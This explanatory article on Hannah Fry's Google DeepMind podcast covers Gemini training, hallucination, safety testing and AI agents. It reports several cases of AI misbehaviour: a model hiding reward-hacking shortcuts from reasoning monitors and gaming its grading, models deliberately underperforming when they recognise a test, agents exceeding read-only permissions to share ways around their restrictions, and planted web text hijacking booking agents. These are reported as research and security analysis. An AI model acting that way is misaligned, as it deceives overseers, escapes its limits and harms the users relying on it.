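# Hannah Fry's Google DeepMind podcast interviews on Gemini, AI agents and robots

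## The podcast, its presenter and the company that commissions it

In *Google DeepMind: The Podcast*, the British mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry asks AI researchers to explain their work to people outside the field. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, commissions the series and supplies most of the guests. The show began in 2019, when the company was still called DeepMind and was best known for systems that each did one thing, such as playing the board game Go. By the 2024 to 2026 episodes, the company had moved on to general-purpose systems, and much of the conversation is about the Gemini models, AI agents, and robots that run on Gemini.

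Gemini is Google's family of general-purpose AI models, first released in December 2023. The models are multimodal, meaning they handle several kinds of input or output, such as text, images, sound and video. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps by taking actions, for instance in a browser or other software. Developers look for weak points in all these systems partly by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm. Several guests also talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, though researchers disagree about exactly what would qualify.

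### Hannah Fry

Fry became the University of Cambridge's first Professor of the Public Understanding of Mathematics at the start of 2025. In *2026 Leelavati Prize* (Jackson, 2026), she calls herself an "accidental broadcaster". After a PhD at University College London in 2011, she joined a group there that modelled cities, including crime patterns and transport, and began giving public talks about its work. Her TED talk on the mathematics of love went viral in 2015. She went on to write books and present on radio and television. Her work includes *Hello World* (2018), a book on being human in an age of machines, and the Royal Institution's televised Christmas Lectures of 2019. In July 2026 she won the Leelavati Prize, which the International Mathematical Union gives every four years for raising public awareness of mathematics. The prize citation, in the Union's *Leelavati Prize 2026* (2026),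 describes her as "one of the foremost global ambassadors for mathematical thinking".

Fry explains things by making people want the answer before she gives it. In an interview for Plus' *The Leelavati Prize 2026* (2026), she named a demonstration from the Christmas Lectures as her favourite. It used 100 wrapped presents, five containing phones and the rest socks or satsumas, and a scanning machine that was supposedly 80% accurate at finding the phones. The audience grew desperate to know why it kept getting things wrong. If the machine is right about 80% of presents of either kind, it picks out four of the five phones but also nineteen of the other 95 presents, so only about one in six of its picks is a phone. Having built this demonstration, Fry knows how little an accuracy figure can mean on its own, which is relevant when her podcast guests talk about reliability.

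Fry is not sceptical about AI in general. Alan Dix's *videos by others* quotes a 2026 New Scientist interview in which she said that AGI is "really not far away at all", by which she meant AI that is at least as good as most humans at any task involving a computer. In the same interview, she warned against treating AI as god-like. Her view on timing is close to that of many people she interviews.

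### From documentary to long interview

People at science festivals and talks kept asking DeepMind's staff what AI is, what it is for and whether it is safe. In *Welcome to the DeepMind podcast*, Fildes and Christie (2019) presented the new series as a way to answer these questions for people the company could not meet in person. They wrote that there was plenty of public discussion of where AI research might lead but "surprisingly little about how AI research is done". DeepMind and Fry had spent twelve months choosing the topics together.

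The first season had eight programmes. In one, Fry played the video game StarCraft II with guidance from Oriol Vinyals, a DeepMind researcher who had once played it professionally. In another, Koray Kavukcuoglu, then director of research, showed her round the company's headquarters. Both men return in later episodes, in much more senior jobs. Fildes and Christie wrote that they did not know whether there would be a second season, but one followed in January 2022. Its nine programmes drew on more than 30 interviews, by DeepMind's count. Both seasons included a visit to the robotics laboratory.

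The podcast released no episodes for more than two years after March 2022. It returned in August 2024 with a new format, and most episodes are now a conversation with one guest, usually 40 to 50 minutes long and available on video as well as audio. This format is better for following the questioning than a half-hour programme assembled from several interviews, because listeners have a better chance to hear whether Fry pressed a point and how the guest responded. Several episodes also end with a few minutes of Fry's reflections, which makes it easier to distinguish her opinions from the guest's.

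These are the conversations that bear most directly on Gemini, agents and robots:

| Date | Guest | System |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2024 | Jeff Dean | Gemini as a multimodal model |
| 12 December 2024 | Oriol Vinyals | Gemini 2.0 and agents |
| 20 December 2024 | Greg Wayne | Project Astra, a prototype AI assistant |
| May 2025 | Carolina Parada | Gemini Robotics |
| December 2025 (video) | Kanishka Rao | Gemini Robotics |
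| 23 June 2026 | Nenad Tomašev | AI agents that deal with one another |
| 19 November 2026 | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Gemini and the path to AGI |

The guests are senior. Google DeepMind introduces Dean as chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research, and Vinyals as a co-lead of Gemini. Kavukcuoglu was Google's Chief AI Architect by the November 2026 episode, according to its description on the podcast directory Moon FM. Other episodes discuss the same systems less directly, including two from 2024, one with Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at the company, and one with the research scientist Iason Gabriel on the ethics of AI assistants.

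### What the commission means for the evidence

The credits end with the words "Commissioned by Google DeepMind". The show's official page, Google DeepMind's *The Podcast*, credits Emma Yousif as "Commissioner & Producer", so the commissioning side also helps make the programmes. Outside companies do some of the work. Whistledown, the production company behind the early seasons, names Google as the client in *DeepMind*, and the credits for the Dean episode list the editor as Rami Tzabar of TellTale Studios. Apple's directory names Fry as the show's creator and Google DeepMind as the copyright holder. The credits and launch announcements don't specify who has final approval of an edit, whether a guest or press officer can ask for an answer to be removed, or the terms of Fry's own engagement.

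Google DeepMind advertises the show with the phrase "No hype. No spin". In the preceding sentence of the blurb, the company calls itself a "world-leading research lab" and promises "extraordinary ways AI is transforming our world". Some episode descriptions also promote its products. The one for a September 2026 episode on weather forecasting directs listeners to read about "our most advanced global weather AI model yet". The slogan is best read as describing the tone the company wants, and a conversation can be sober while the choice of guest and subject still favours the company.

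The company has briefly defended its choice of guests in public. Fildes and Christie conceded in 2019 that their series mostly featured DeepMind's own staff, although research organisations around the world work on AI. They called this "a practical decision" that made it easier to record interviews and try out ideas, and they invited listeners to write in if they wanted a wider range of voices. That is a fair reason for a first podcast, but a weaker one now that the show has run to 47 episodes with a studio crew. Every guest in the table above still works for the company. Outsiders occasionally appear, such as the biologist Paul Nurse and the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, who took audience questions in a November 2024 episode from a science forum, but they were there to discuss AI in science, not to assess Gemini.

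There appears to be no published criticism of the arrangement, or none that attracted notice. Early outside comment was warm. In the American Mathematical Society's *Diving into the DeepMind podcast* (2019), the writer was "extremely excited" by the launch and repeated the company's reasons for it without objection. Fry seems to have made no public comment on working for a company whose staff she questions. On an old version of the show's website, DeepMind quotes one promotional line from her, about having "seen some pretty extraordinary things" in the laboratory. The subject does not come up in her Plus interview, and Jackson's prize profile, which covers her lectures, books, documentaries and an earlier BBC podcast, omits the DeepMind series. The lack of comment is weak evidence of anything, because companies often hire well-known presenters and critics may have had larger complaints about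 AI laboratories than their podcasts.

How far a reader can rely on the interviews depends on the kind of claim. When Vinyals explains how his team trains a model, or Parada how a robot turns an instruction into a movement, they are describing work they know first-hand, and few people outside the company could describe it better. The interviews are also good evidence of what the company is willing to say in public about its systems, and of how it wants a lay audience to picture them. They are much weaker evidence of how well the systems work, because a guest who calls a model reliable or safe has a stake in the answer, and no rival or independent tester is present to disagree. Such claims need checking against published results, preferably from people who do not work for Google.

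Admissions of weakness deserve somewhat more trust than boasts because they run against the speaker's interest, though a guest may be happy to admit a fault that the next version is about to fix. The company's commission clearly does not keep awkward subjects out of the podcast. According to its description, the 2022 robotics episode would reveal "why so many robotics demonstrations are faking it". The chapter list for Google DeepMind's *Redefining Robotics with Carolina Parada* includes a chapter on safety from minute 37 to minute 42, and almost seven of the 43 minutes in the June 2026 episode on agents are about security and traps for agents.

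The company supplies the chapter lists and episode descriptions, which show that a topic came up but not what Fry asked or what the guest conceded. Where no transcript exists, a heading like "Safety" supports only the claim that the two discussed safety. The absence of a question also proves little, because a listener cannot tell whether Fry never asked it or an editor cut it.

### Fry's AI programmes outside the company

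An obvious check on the podcast is to compare it with Fry's coverage of AI when somebody else is paying. In October 2026 BBC Two began showing *The Future with Hannah Fry*, a six-part documentary series whose subjects run from animal communication to water shortages. One episode covers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The series is older than that date suggests. TechRadar's *How to watch The Future with Hannah Fry season 2 for free* describes it as the second season of a series that had already aired in the United States, Canada and Australia in 2024. Episode Calendar's *The Future With Hannah Fry* lists it under Bloomberg Television. An online copy of the AI episode is dated 13 September 2024, two days after the podcast released Fry's conversation with Jeff Dean.

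Fry worked on the podcast and the documentary in the same season. For the podcast, she talked to Google DeepMind's chief scientist about the long-term potential of models like Gemini. For the documentary, she went to Berkeley to see robots that learn about the world for themselves, and to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to ask what intelligence is, according to Windfall Films' *The Future with Hannah Fry Series 2*. Recall's summary of the episode, *What Does the AI Boom Really Mean for Humanity?* (2024), includes her interviews with Sergey Levine, who thinks AI may need to interact physically with the world before it can reach superintelligence, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who voiced concerns about where the technology is going. The headline of the review in The Irish Times' *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026) used the film's comparison with gorillas to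 raise the question of whether AI could do to people what people did to gorillas by putting them in zoos.

The documentary included an alarmed outsider and the podcast's Gemini, agent and robotics episodes do not, but the contrast is easy to overstate. The publicity for both programmes raises the question of whether AI is overhyped, and the podcast had run its own episode on existential threats, with Dragan, only two weeks before Dean's. The film also came out before Gemini 2.0 and Gemini Robotics, so it can't be used to test most of the later interviews.

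*AI Confidential with Hannah Fry*, a three-part series that the BBC made with the Open University and began showing on 23 February 2026, is closer in time to the podcast. The Open University's *AI Confidential* describes it as investigating what happens when AI meets "real human lives", including both the harm AI can do and its potential. BBC Science Focus' *'I don’t think it’s that weird'* reports that people in the series use AI to imitate dead relatives, to drive their cars, or as friends and lovers. Fry starts there with the people affected by AI, whereas on the podcast she interviews the people who build it.

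## The Gemini models: training, reliability and testing before release

When Google announced Gemini in December 2023, it stressed that it had built the models to be multimodal from the start. Google trained them on text, images and sound together, whereas developers of many earlier systems trained a separate part for each and then joined the parts. Software first cuts each input into small pieces called tokens, such as a fragment of a word or a patch of a picture, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model can then process a photograph and its caption in the same way and learn how they relate.

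In a 53-minute episode in September 2024, Jeff Dean and Fry discussed Google's beginnings, early neural networks and what multimodal models might eventually achieve, according to Google DeepMind's description. The description doesn't include his reasons for making Gemini multimodal. Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder and at the time its chief executive, gave a related reason in December 2025, when Fry asked what a world model can do that a language model can't. (A world model predicts how a scene will change as things move and interact.) Hassabis said that language had turned out to contain more about the world than even linguists may have imagined, but that much about space and movement is hard to put into words. Robots and assistants on phones or glasses would need that knowledge. This is also a reason to train Gemini on pictures and video as well as text.

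Gemini has since become much better at making pictures as well as interpreting them. Hassabis gave the example of Nano Banana Pro, an image tool that uses Gemini, which Google had launched about a week before the recording. He said it could take a picture of a complicated plane, label the parts and draw the plane with them exposed. He thought this was getting towards "a kind of AGI for imaging", though his evidence was posts he had seen on social media.

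### Imitation, then reinforcement

Oriol Vinyals explained how Gemini models are trained in December 2024, just as Gemini 2.0 came out. The description of Fry's episode *Gemini 2.0 and the Evolution of Agentic AI with Oriol Vinyals* lists two steps, pre-training by imitation learning and post-training by reinforcement learning.

In pre-training, the model takes a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The program adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the penalty a little smaller, and repeats this over an enormous amount of data. "Imitation" is a good word for this, because training rewards matching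 what people wrote, whether or not it was true.

In post-training, that imitator produces its own answers, something scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. This lets the model get better than the examples it copied, but the model also learns whatever earns the score, which may differ from what the developers wanted.

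Fry and Hassabis returned to this division a year later, comparing the models with DeepMind's game-playing systems. AlphaGo first learned from human games of Go and then improved by playing itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, used no human games and played better. Fry asked whether the models the company was now building included a scientific or mathematical version of AlphaZero. Hassabis said they were more like AlphaGo, because they start from human knowledge on the internet and then need search or "thinking" on top. He wanted to get that working before trying a system that discovers knowledge for itself. He said nobody yet knew how to use the models as reliably as AlphaGo, which had the advantage of only having to play a game.

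Vinyals and Fry also discussed the difficulty of scaling, which means trying to improve models with more data, more computing power and larger networks. At the time many people expected scaling to stop working soon, partly because developers were running out of text. After Gemini 3 had come top on a range of benchmarks, Fry asked Hassabis, "Wasn't there supposed to be a problem with scaling hitting a wall?" He said the company had never seen a wall, though there might be diminishing returns. Performance no longer doubled on every benchmark with each release, as it perhaps had three or four years before, but he said the gains still justified the cost. He added that models could help with the data shortage by generating their own data, especially in coding and mathematics, where a program can verify the answer. He described the company's effort as half scaling and half innovation, and bet that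 AGI would need both.

Hassabis had an obvious interest in saying this, and he added that other companies had made slower progress. Events so far have supported him. By October 2026 Google had released Gemini 4 Argon, and its internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

The two-step account of 2024 is now incomplete, because later Gemini models also spend extra computing time working through a problem before they answer. Hassabis thought this was promising but inconsistent, since the models didn't always use the time to check their output, and he put progress at perhaps "50% of the way there". Neither training step lets a model keep learning after its release, an ability he considered a critical missing piece for AGI.

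### Wrong answers given with confidence

The interview Google DeepMind released on 16 December 2025, a few weeks after Gemini 3, is the best record of how Fry questions a guest about Gemini's reliability, because it has a full transcript. Fry called the model "exceptional" but raised its weaknesses twice in the first half of the conversation.

Fry first asked why AI systems could win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and yet make basic mistakes in school-level problems. Hassabis said they could perform at PhD level on some tasks and below high-school level on others, a pattern some people call "jagged intelligence", and that they still couldn't play a decent game of chess. One cause he gave was that a model's input arrives in tokens that can each cover several letters, so a model that miscounts the letters in a word may never have received them individually. He said developers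 could fix faults like this one by one and then see what was left. Fry didn't ask what he expected to be left, and went on to her question about AlphaZero.

Fry was more persistent about hallucination, or stating false things as fact. She cited a measure showing that Gemini 3 could still answer when it should decline, and asked whether Gemini could be built to give a "confidence score", as AlphaFold does. AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein shapes, gives a confidence rating for each part of a predicted structure. Hassabis said yes, and that Gemini needed this. He said that as models improve, they become better at identifying what they know, but Gemini "still sometimes forces itself to answer when it probably shouldn't". He thought many of its hallucinations were such answers.

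Fry said that the model presumably already had some measure of probability for the next token. Hassabis agreed, but said this didn't show how confident the model was in an entire fact or statement. He is right. A model naming the author of an obscure book may be unsure among ten first names, but once it has produced "Mar", the token "garet" is almost certain, and so is the grammar of the rest of the sentence. Most of the tokens in a false statement can therefore have high probabilities. A true statement can also have a low probability, because the probability is spread over the many ways to word it. Hassabis proposed that the model use its thinking steps to go back over what it had just written. At the moment, he said, it was like talking to someone on a bad day who says the first thing that comes to mind.

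He also said that the company had to work out how to train a model to give uncertainty as an answer. Part of the difficulty is how to score answers. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, the model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, answering gains points on average only when the model's probability of being right, *p*, is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, when it is more than 75% sure. This only works if the model's estimate of *p* is reasonably accurate, and too high a penalty makes the model decline to answer questions it could have got right.

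After that one follow-up, Fry moved on to simulated worlds. In the released episode she never asked how often Gemini 3 gives a wrong answer, what the numbers were on the measure she had cited, or what users should do until the company finds the missing piece. She could have returned to these questions later, when she asked how to build a helpful chatbot without creating "echo chambers of one", in which people talk themselves into extreme views. Hassabis said Gemini 3 had a "scientific personality" that would push back in a friendly way on claims that made no sense, such as that the earth is flat. He added that the company wanted people to use its models for medicine and health issues. Fry didn't connect this with his earlier statement that the model sometimes answered when it shouldn't. He gave no measurement of how often the new personality pushes back, and she didn't ask for one.

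Eight months later, Fry gave the subject a whole episode with Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and vice-president of research at Google DeepMind who has worked on the mathematics of uncertainty for 30 years. The episode's description on Moon FM presents self-doubt as a human trait that today's AI seems to lack, and better handling of uncertainty as possibly one of the missing pieces. The chapter list includes two minutes on correctness and confidence and ten on Bayesian thinking in AI, but it doesn't include Ghahramani's explanation of why models lack self-doubt.

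The chapter titles refer to well-understood ideas. Correctness is whether an answer is right, and confidence is the probability the model assigns to its being right. The two match when, for example, about 80% of the answers a model marks as 80% certain are right. Bayesian methods are rules for changing confidence as evidence comes in. For example, if two explanations start out equally likely and a new observation is four times as likely under the first, confidence in the first rises to 80%. A fully Bayesian network would keep many plausible settings of its weights and measure uncertainty by how much their answers differ. That would take a great deal of computing for a model of Gemini's size, so developers generally train one set of weights and try to estimate its uncertainty afterwards. The company was still treating the question as open in August 2026, which suggests that it had not yet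 found the piece Hassabis described as missing.

### Testing before release

In a 2024 conversation with Fry, Hassabis said that specialists first red-team a new model, then a limited group uses it in a closed beta, and then the company releases it to the public. Each stage exposes the model to more people, who will try things its developers didn't think of, while the company can still change or withdraw it. His main worry about open-source models was that a company can't recall them once people have downloaded them, whereas it can cut off a bad actor who uses a model on its own servers. He suggested that laboratories might open-source only models about a year behind the best.

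He also said that deception was the dangerous ability he most wanted to test for. If a model can deceive its testers, they can't trust the results of their other tests.

Google's practice has drawn complaints. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the company published a key document on the model's capabilities and risks weeks after releasing it, and that an AI governance expert called the document "meager" and "worrisome". The campaign group PauseAI argues in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the release broke promises Google had made to governments in 2024, around the AI summit in Seoul. The delay doesn't prove that Google skipped the tests, but it meant that people used the model for weeks before anyone outside the company could examine the results. Staged release makes such disputes more likely, because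 a company can regard a model as still on trial when much of the public already has it.

The timing was better for Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and Kavukcuoglu opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October. The company published its account of its safety work the same day.

The tests have also come to cover more. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers the model that Fry asked Hassabis about. It lists four areas of severe risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and the automation of AI research. For misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, Google had only an "exploratory approach". Eleven months later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) included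 a chapter of about thirty pages on loss of control, with a section on cheating and overreach. It lists independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The weapons chapter also has a section on whether the model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, a problem Hassabis raised in 2024.

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch bad behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to get the score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone relying on the written reasoning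 would have missed these unmentioned shortcuts.

Reasoning that mentioned a shortcut lost points, so the model learned in training to leave that evidence out. This explanation doesn't require any intention to deceive. Dragan and Popa gave the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. They also reported that Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

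The result makes the 2024 account less reassuring. Red-teamers and beta users can find many faults in a finished model, but a fault in training can make the model harder to inspect before any of them see it. Google published the result even though doing so was against its own interest. Fry interviewed Anca Dragan about AI safety in August 2024, and in July 2026 Fry spent about ten minutes discussing the monitoring of written reasoning with the researcher Neel Nanda, according to the chapter list on Moon FM. Both conversations came before Google published these figures.

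### Products and recursive self-improvement

Koray Kavukcuoglu spoke to Fry five weeks after Argon's public release. Moon FM's copy of the episode description lists three subjects: why real-world products are "essential to building AGI", how Gemini's architecture keeps changing, and recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. The description omits his arguments, and no transcript appears to be public.

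One plausible argument for releasing products is that millions of users bring a model tasks, and find failures, that no laboratory would invent. Products also bring in money for computing power. Hassabis had given Fry a different view eleven months earlier. She read him his own remark that, if he had had his way, "we would have left AI in the lab for longer", and asked whether anything had been lost. He said something had been both lost and gained. His original plan was to build towards AGI slowly in the laboratory, studying the safety of each step, while releasing specialised tools like AlphaFold along the way. Chatbots then became popular, which brought far more resources into the field and let the public use models only a couple of months behind the best. It also started a "pretty crazy race" that made rigorous science harder. Kavukcuoglu's episode treats products as essential, but Hassabis's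 original plan for AGI didn't depend on selling a general-purpose assistant.

Kavukcuoglu's fullest public remarks on self-improvement come from a separate interview, which the Financial Times published on 29 November, ten days after the podcast. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Kavukcuoglu linked it to the company's stronger position against its competitors.

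In practice, AI systems help researchers design networks, tune settings, generate training data and debug the next model, as Faisal (2026) explains in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop future Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). Faisal reports that Kavukcuoglu expects humans to keep overseeing this process.

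Google had sounded much more cautious in October. In its report on Argon, it found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans stayed involved. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That fits with an earlier figure from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In April, AI was generating 75% of new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers had to approve it.

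The October and November statements are partly compatible, because speeding up one part of a job may not make the whole job much faster. If coding takes 30% of the time needed to develop a model and AI makes it five times faster, coding falls to 6% of the original total. The other work still takes 70%, so the whole job goes only about 1.3 times as fast. AI could therefore help the researchers a lot without changing the overall trend much.

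They are harder to reconcile on the reasons for recent progress. Argon scored above the company's usual trend, which Google attributed in October to more computing power and organisational investment. In November, Kavukcuoglu attributed much of the laboratory's gains to AI. He may have been referring to later models, since Google released Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon between Argon's launch and 18 November. Each statement also suited its audience. Automated AI research is one of the risks Google tests for, so a finding of little acceleration is reassuring in a safety report. But a company competing for customers and investors benefits from saying that its AI is speeding up its research.

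The October finding is stronger evidence for the period it covers than the run of releases Kavukcuoglu cited, because Google based it on a capability index and a count of code changes. Faisal describes the four models as variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can release four variants in five weeks without its research speeding up.

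## AI agents: assistants, delegation and misuse

Eight days after Fry's episode with Vinyals on Gemini 2.0 and agents, the podcast released a conversation in which she tried out Project Astra, a research prototype of an assistant that can see, hear and talk with a person in real time. Greg Wayne, a director in research at Google DeepMind, compared it to "a little parrot on your shoulder". Google's *Listen to our podcast conversation about Project Astra* mentions language learning, reminders and fashion advice as possible uses. A mistake in any of these would usually do the user little harm, but agents raise harder questions when they can also spend money or send messages.

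Fry tested Astra's languages during the recording, and she and Wayne discussed its strengths and limitations, according to the episode description in Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* (2024). The description omits the test's result and the specific limitations. Even a flawless demonstration would be a small sample. For example, an assistant that misunderstands one request in ten has a 59% chance of getting five in a row right.

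### Whose interests an assistant serves

A month earlier, Fry had talked about assistants with Iason Gabriel, who taught moral and political philosophy at Oxford before joining Google. The team behind Google's office software published part of their conversation, edited for clarity and length, as *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025).

Gabriel described an assistant as an agent with a special relationship to its user, which "does what I tell it to do within reason". The paper behind the episode, which he wrote with dozens of colleagues, defines an assistant by its natural-language interface and its ability to plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026).

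"Within reason" matters because others besides the user have a stake in what the assistant does. The chapter list for Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of AI Assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2024) shows almost three minutes on "tetradic value alignment", which in the paper means a balance among the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant favours the developer over the user if it steers the user towards the developer's paid services, and favours the user over everybody else if it helps them harass a neighbour. Gabriel deserves credit for treating his own employer's interests as a possible source of trouble. The printed version omits this discussion and the chapter on deception.

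Fry also asked, "Do we actually want to think of our AI as though it's human?" Gabriel said that it depended on the context. Natural speech makes an assistant easier to use, but he didn't want people to forget they were dealing with an AI, and he said an AI shouldn't pretend to be human. He added that there was a lot of evidence that AI companions could be good for people. Users reported better wellbeing, he said, and better conversations with other people because they could rehearse them first. As he described it, this evidence is fairly weak, because people who choose a companion and keep using it are the most likely to say that it helps, and their reports can't show how they would have felt without it.

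Fry's best question was about what happens when everyone has an assistant. She said people will want the assistant that gives them the advantage, just as they want to buy the driverless car that will save their own life. Gabriel replied that assistants didn't have to compete in a chaotic market and that a coordinated system might work much better. In the printed version, he didn't explain who would set up such a system or why the owner of the best assistant would join it.

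### When one agent hands work to another

Nenad Tomašev, one of Gabriel's co-authors on the assistants paper, talked to Fry about large populations of agents in June 2026. The longest chapter in Moon FM's list, at 11 minutes, is about agents in science and research. Delegation between agents takes up seven minutes, and security and traps take up about 16% of the 42:37 episode, from 22:46 to 29:31. The show notes name three papers led by Tomašev that explain the ideas in much more detail than the chapter titles do.

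In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define delegation as splitting up a job and also handing over authority and responsibility, with clear limits and some basis for trust. They argue that existing agent systems mostly split up tasks by simple rules and neglect the rest.

Suppose a user asks her assistant to book a refundable hotel room in Lisbon for less than £300. The assistant passes the search to another company's booking agent, but shortens the request and drops the word "refundable". The booking agent finds a room for £280, checks it against the request it received and reports success. The assistant pays for the room, and when the user falls ill and has to cancel, she can't get a refund.

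The booking agent did what the assistant asked and reported that the job was done. The mistake was the assistant's, but the user never saw the message between the two agents and would need a record of it to prove that. In a chain of five or six agents, finding the one at fault could take more time than the booking was worth. Tomašev and his co-authors warn of an "accountability vacuum" in long chains. They also borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations, where it means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If every agent has a wide zone, a small misunderstanding can pass all the way down the chain. They want agents to question a request that breaks no rule but is unclear in context.

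Hostile content can cause the same loss even if the assistant passes the request on correctly. Suppose someone has planted text on a hotel's web page to mislead AI agents about the terms of a room. A language model takes in its instructions and the page as one stream of tokens, so it can treat the planted text as trustworthy information or as an instruction. The booking agent then reports a refundable room at £280, and the assistant checks the report and finds nothing wrong. A cryptographic signature wouldn't help, because it proves only who sent the report.

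Tomašev and colleagues propose limiting what each agent can do. The booking agent should be able to search for rooms but have no access to the user's bank card or inbox. If misled, it could then recommend a bad room but couldn't spend the user's money. Because a payment is hard to reverse, the assistant should ask the user before making one. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in a chain of agents where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and get fresh authority from the human.

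The firebreak seems the most practical idea in the paper, because it needs no new cryptography and the user would know whom to complain to. But software can't pay compensation, so a person or company has to take responsibility for each agent. The proposals also conflict with one another, as the paper acknowledges. If the assistant asks for approval too often, the user will start approving without reading. If checks are expensive, careful agents will lose business to careless ones, and only richer users may be able to afford safety.

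Agents can also exceed their permissions. In *Import AI 472*, Jack Clark (a co-founder of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's and Google's main competitors) describes an incident in June 2026 in which OpenAI's agents were supposed only to read the internet but found a way to write to it. Researchers discovered about 18,000 of the agents' posts on an obscure German wiki, which the agents had used to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions.

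### Markets of agents, and agents that think alike

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if AI agents traded mostly with one another, in what they call a sandbox economy. They classify such economies by whether someone designed them or they simply grew, and by how "permeable" they are, meaning how easily events inside affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect a large, permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless something changes.

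In one of their examples, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One user cares most about being near the beach and the other about public transport. The assistants bid, and the winner compensates the loser in a currency that only agents use. The loser can spend this on a later request that matters more to its user. Both people may end up better off than if the accommodation had gone to whoever booked first.

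That works best if the two assistants are about equally good. The paper cites early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, as Fry had suspected when she talked to Gabriel. Agents can also haggle far more often than people can, so a small advantage in each deal could add up to a large one. Their speed is a danger too. Automated traders helped to cause a sudden collapse in share prices in the "flash crash" of 2010, and a similar crash among agents could spread to the rest of the economy. Giving agents a separate currency might contain some of the damage, but sealing them off completely would make them useless, because tasks such as booking a hotel have to take effect in the real world.

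This paper, which Gabriel also co-wrote, makes his answer to Fry look optimistic. No single company or government controls how permeable the economy becomes, so changing that would require many competitors to act together. A coordinated system may well be better for everyone and still not be built.

Fry and Tomašev spent about three minutes on "cognitive monoculture", the risk that too many agents depend on the same few models or the same safety training. Suppose a booking agent makes a mistake in 10% of jobs, and a second agent checks its work and misses 10% of mistakes. If the misses are unrelated to the kind of mistake, only 1% of jobs go wrong unnoticed. But if both agents run on the same model and share its blind spots, the checker may miss nearly all of the mistakes, and the share of jobs that go wrong unnoticed rises towards 10%.

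The last six minutes are on distributed intelligence. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They give the example of a group of agents producing a financial report that none could produce alone. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse the trends, and a coordinator assigns the work and writes the summary. With enough agents and skills, such a network might be able to do almost anything a person can. Google's pre-release tests examine a model the company is about to launch, but a patchwork would have no launch date and might emerge without anyone noticing.

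The case for a patchwork coming first has weakened somewhat since the paper appeared. It relied partly on gaps in individual agents' abilities. The paper put most models' limit on software tasks at under three hours, but the strongest agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The cost argument has held up better, because a business has little reason to pay for the most powerful model when a cheap specialist will do.

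The paper proposes four layers of defence: rules for the market, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation from outside. The market rules include automatic halts when activity becomes abnormal, and an identity for every agent that can be traced to its legal owner. That identity would supply the person or company that a liability firebreak needs. The paper suggests that a market may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because overseers can watch transactions more easily than thoughts. It also acknowledges that a capable network could overwhelm or manipulate the humans meant to approve its actions. The layers form a strong defence only if they tend to fail separately, which a monoculture makes less likely.

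### Attackers and defenders

In October 2025, the podcast covered deliberate attacks in a two-part conversation with Four Flynn, Google DeepMind's vice-president of security. The first part, *Pt.1 Beyond Phishing* (Google DeepMind, 2025), came out on 9 October. Its show notes don't summarise what he said, but they link to further reading, including *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), a post Flynn had co-written three days earlier. Kotsovinos and Flynn wrote that criminals, scammers and state-backed attackers were "already exploring" how to use AI. They mentioned faster attacks and more sophisticated social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information).

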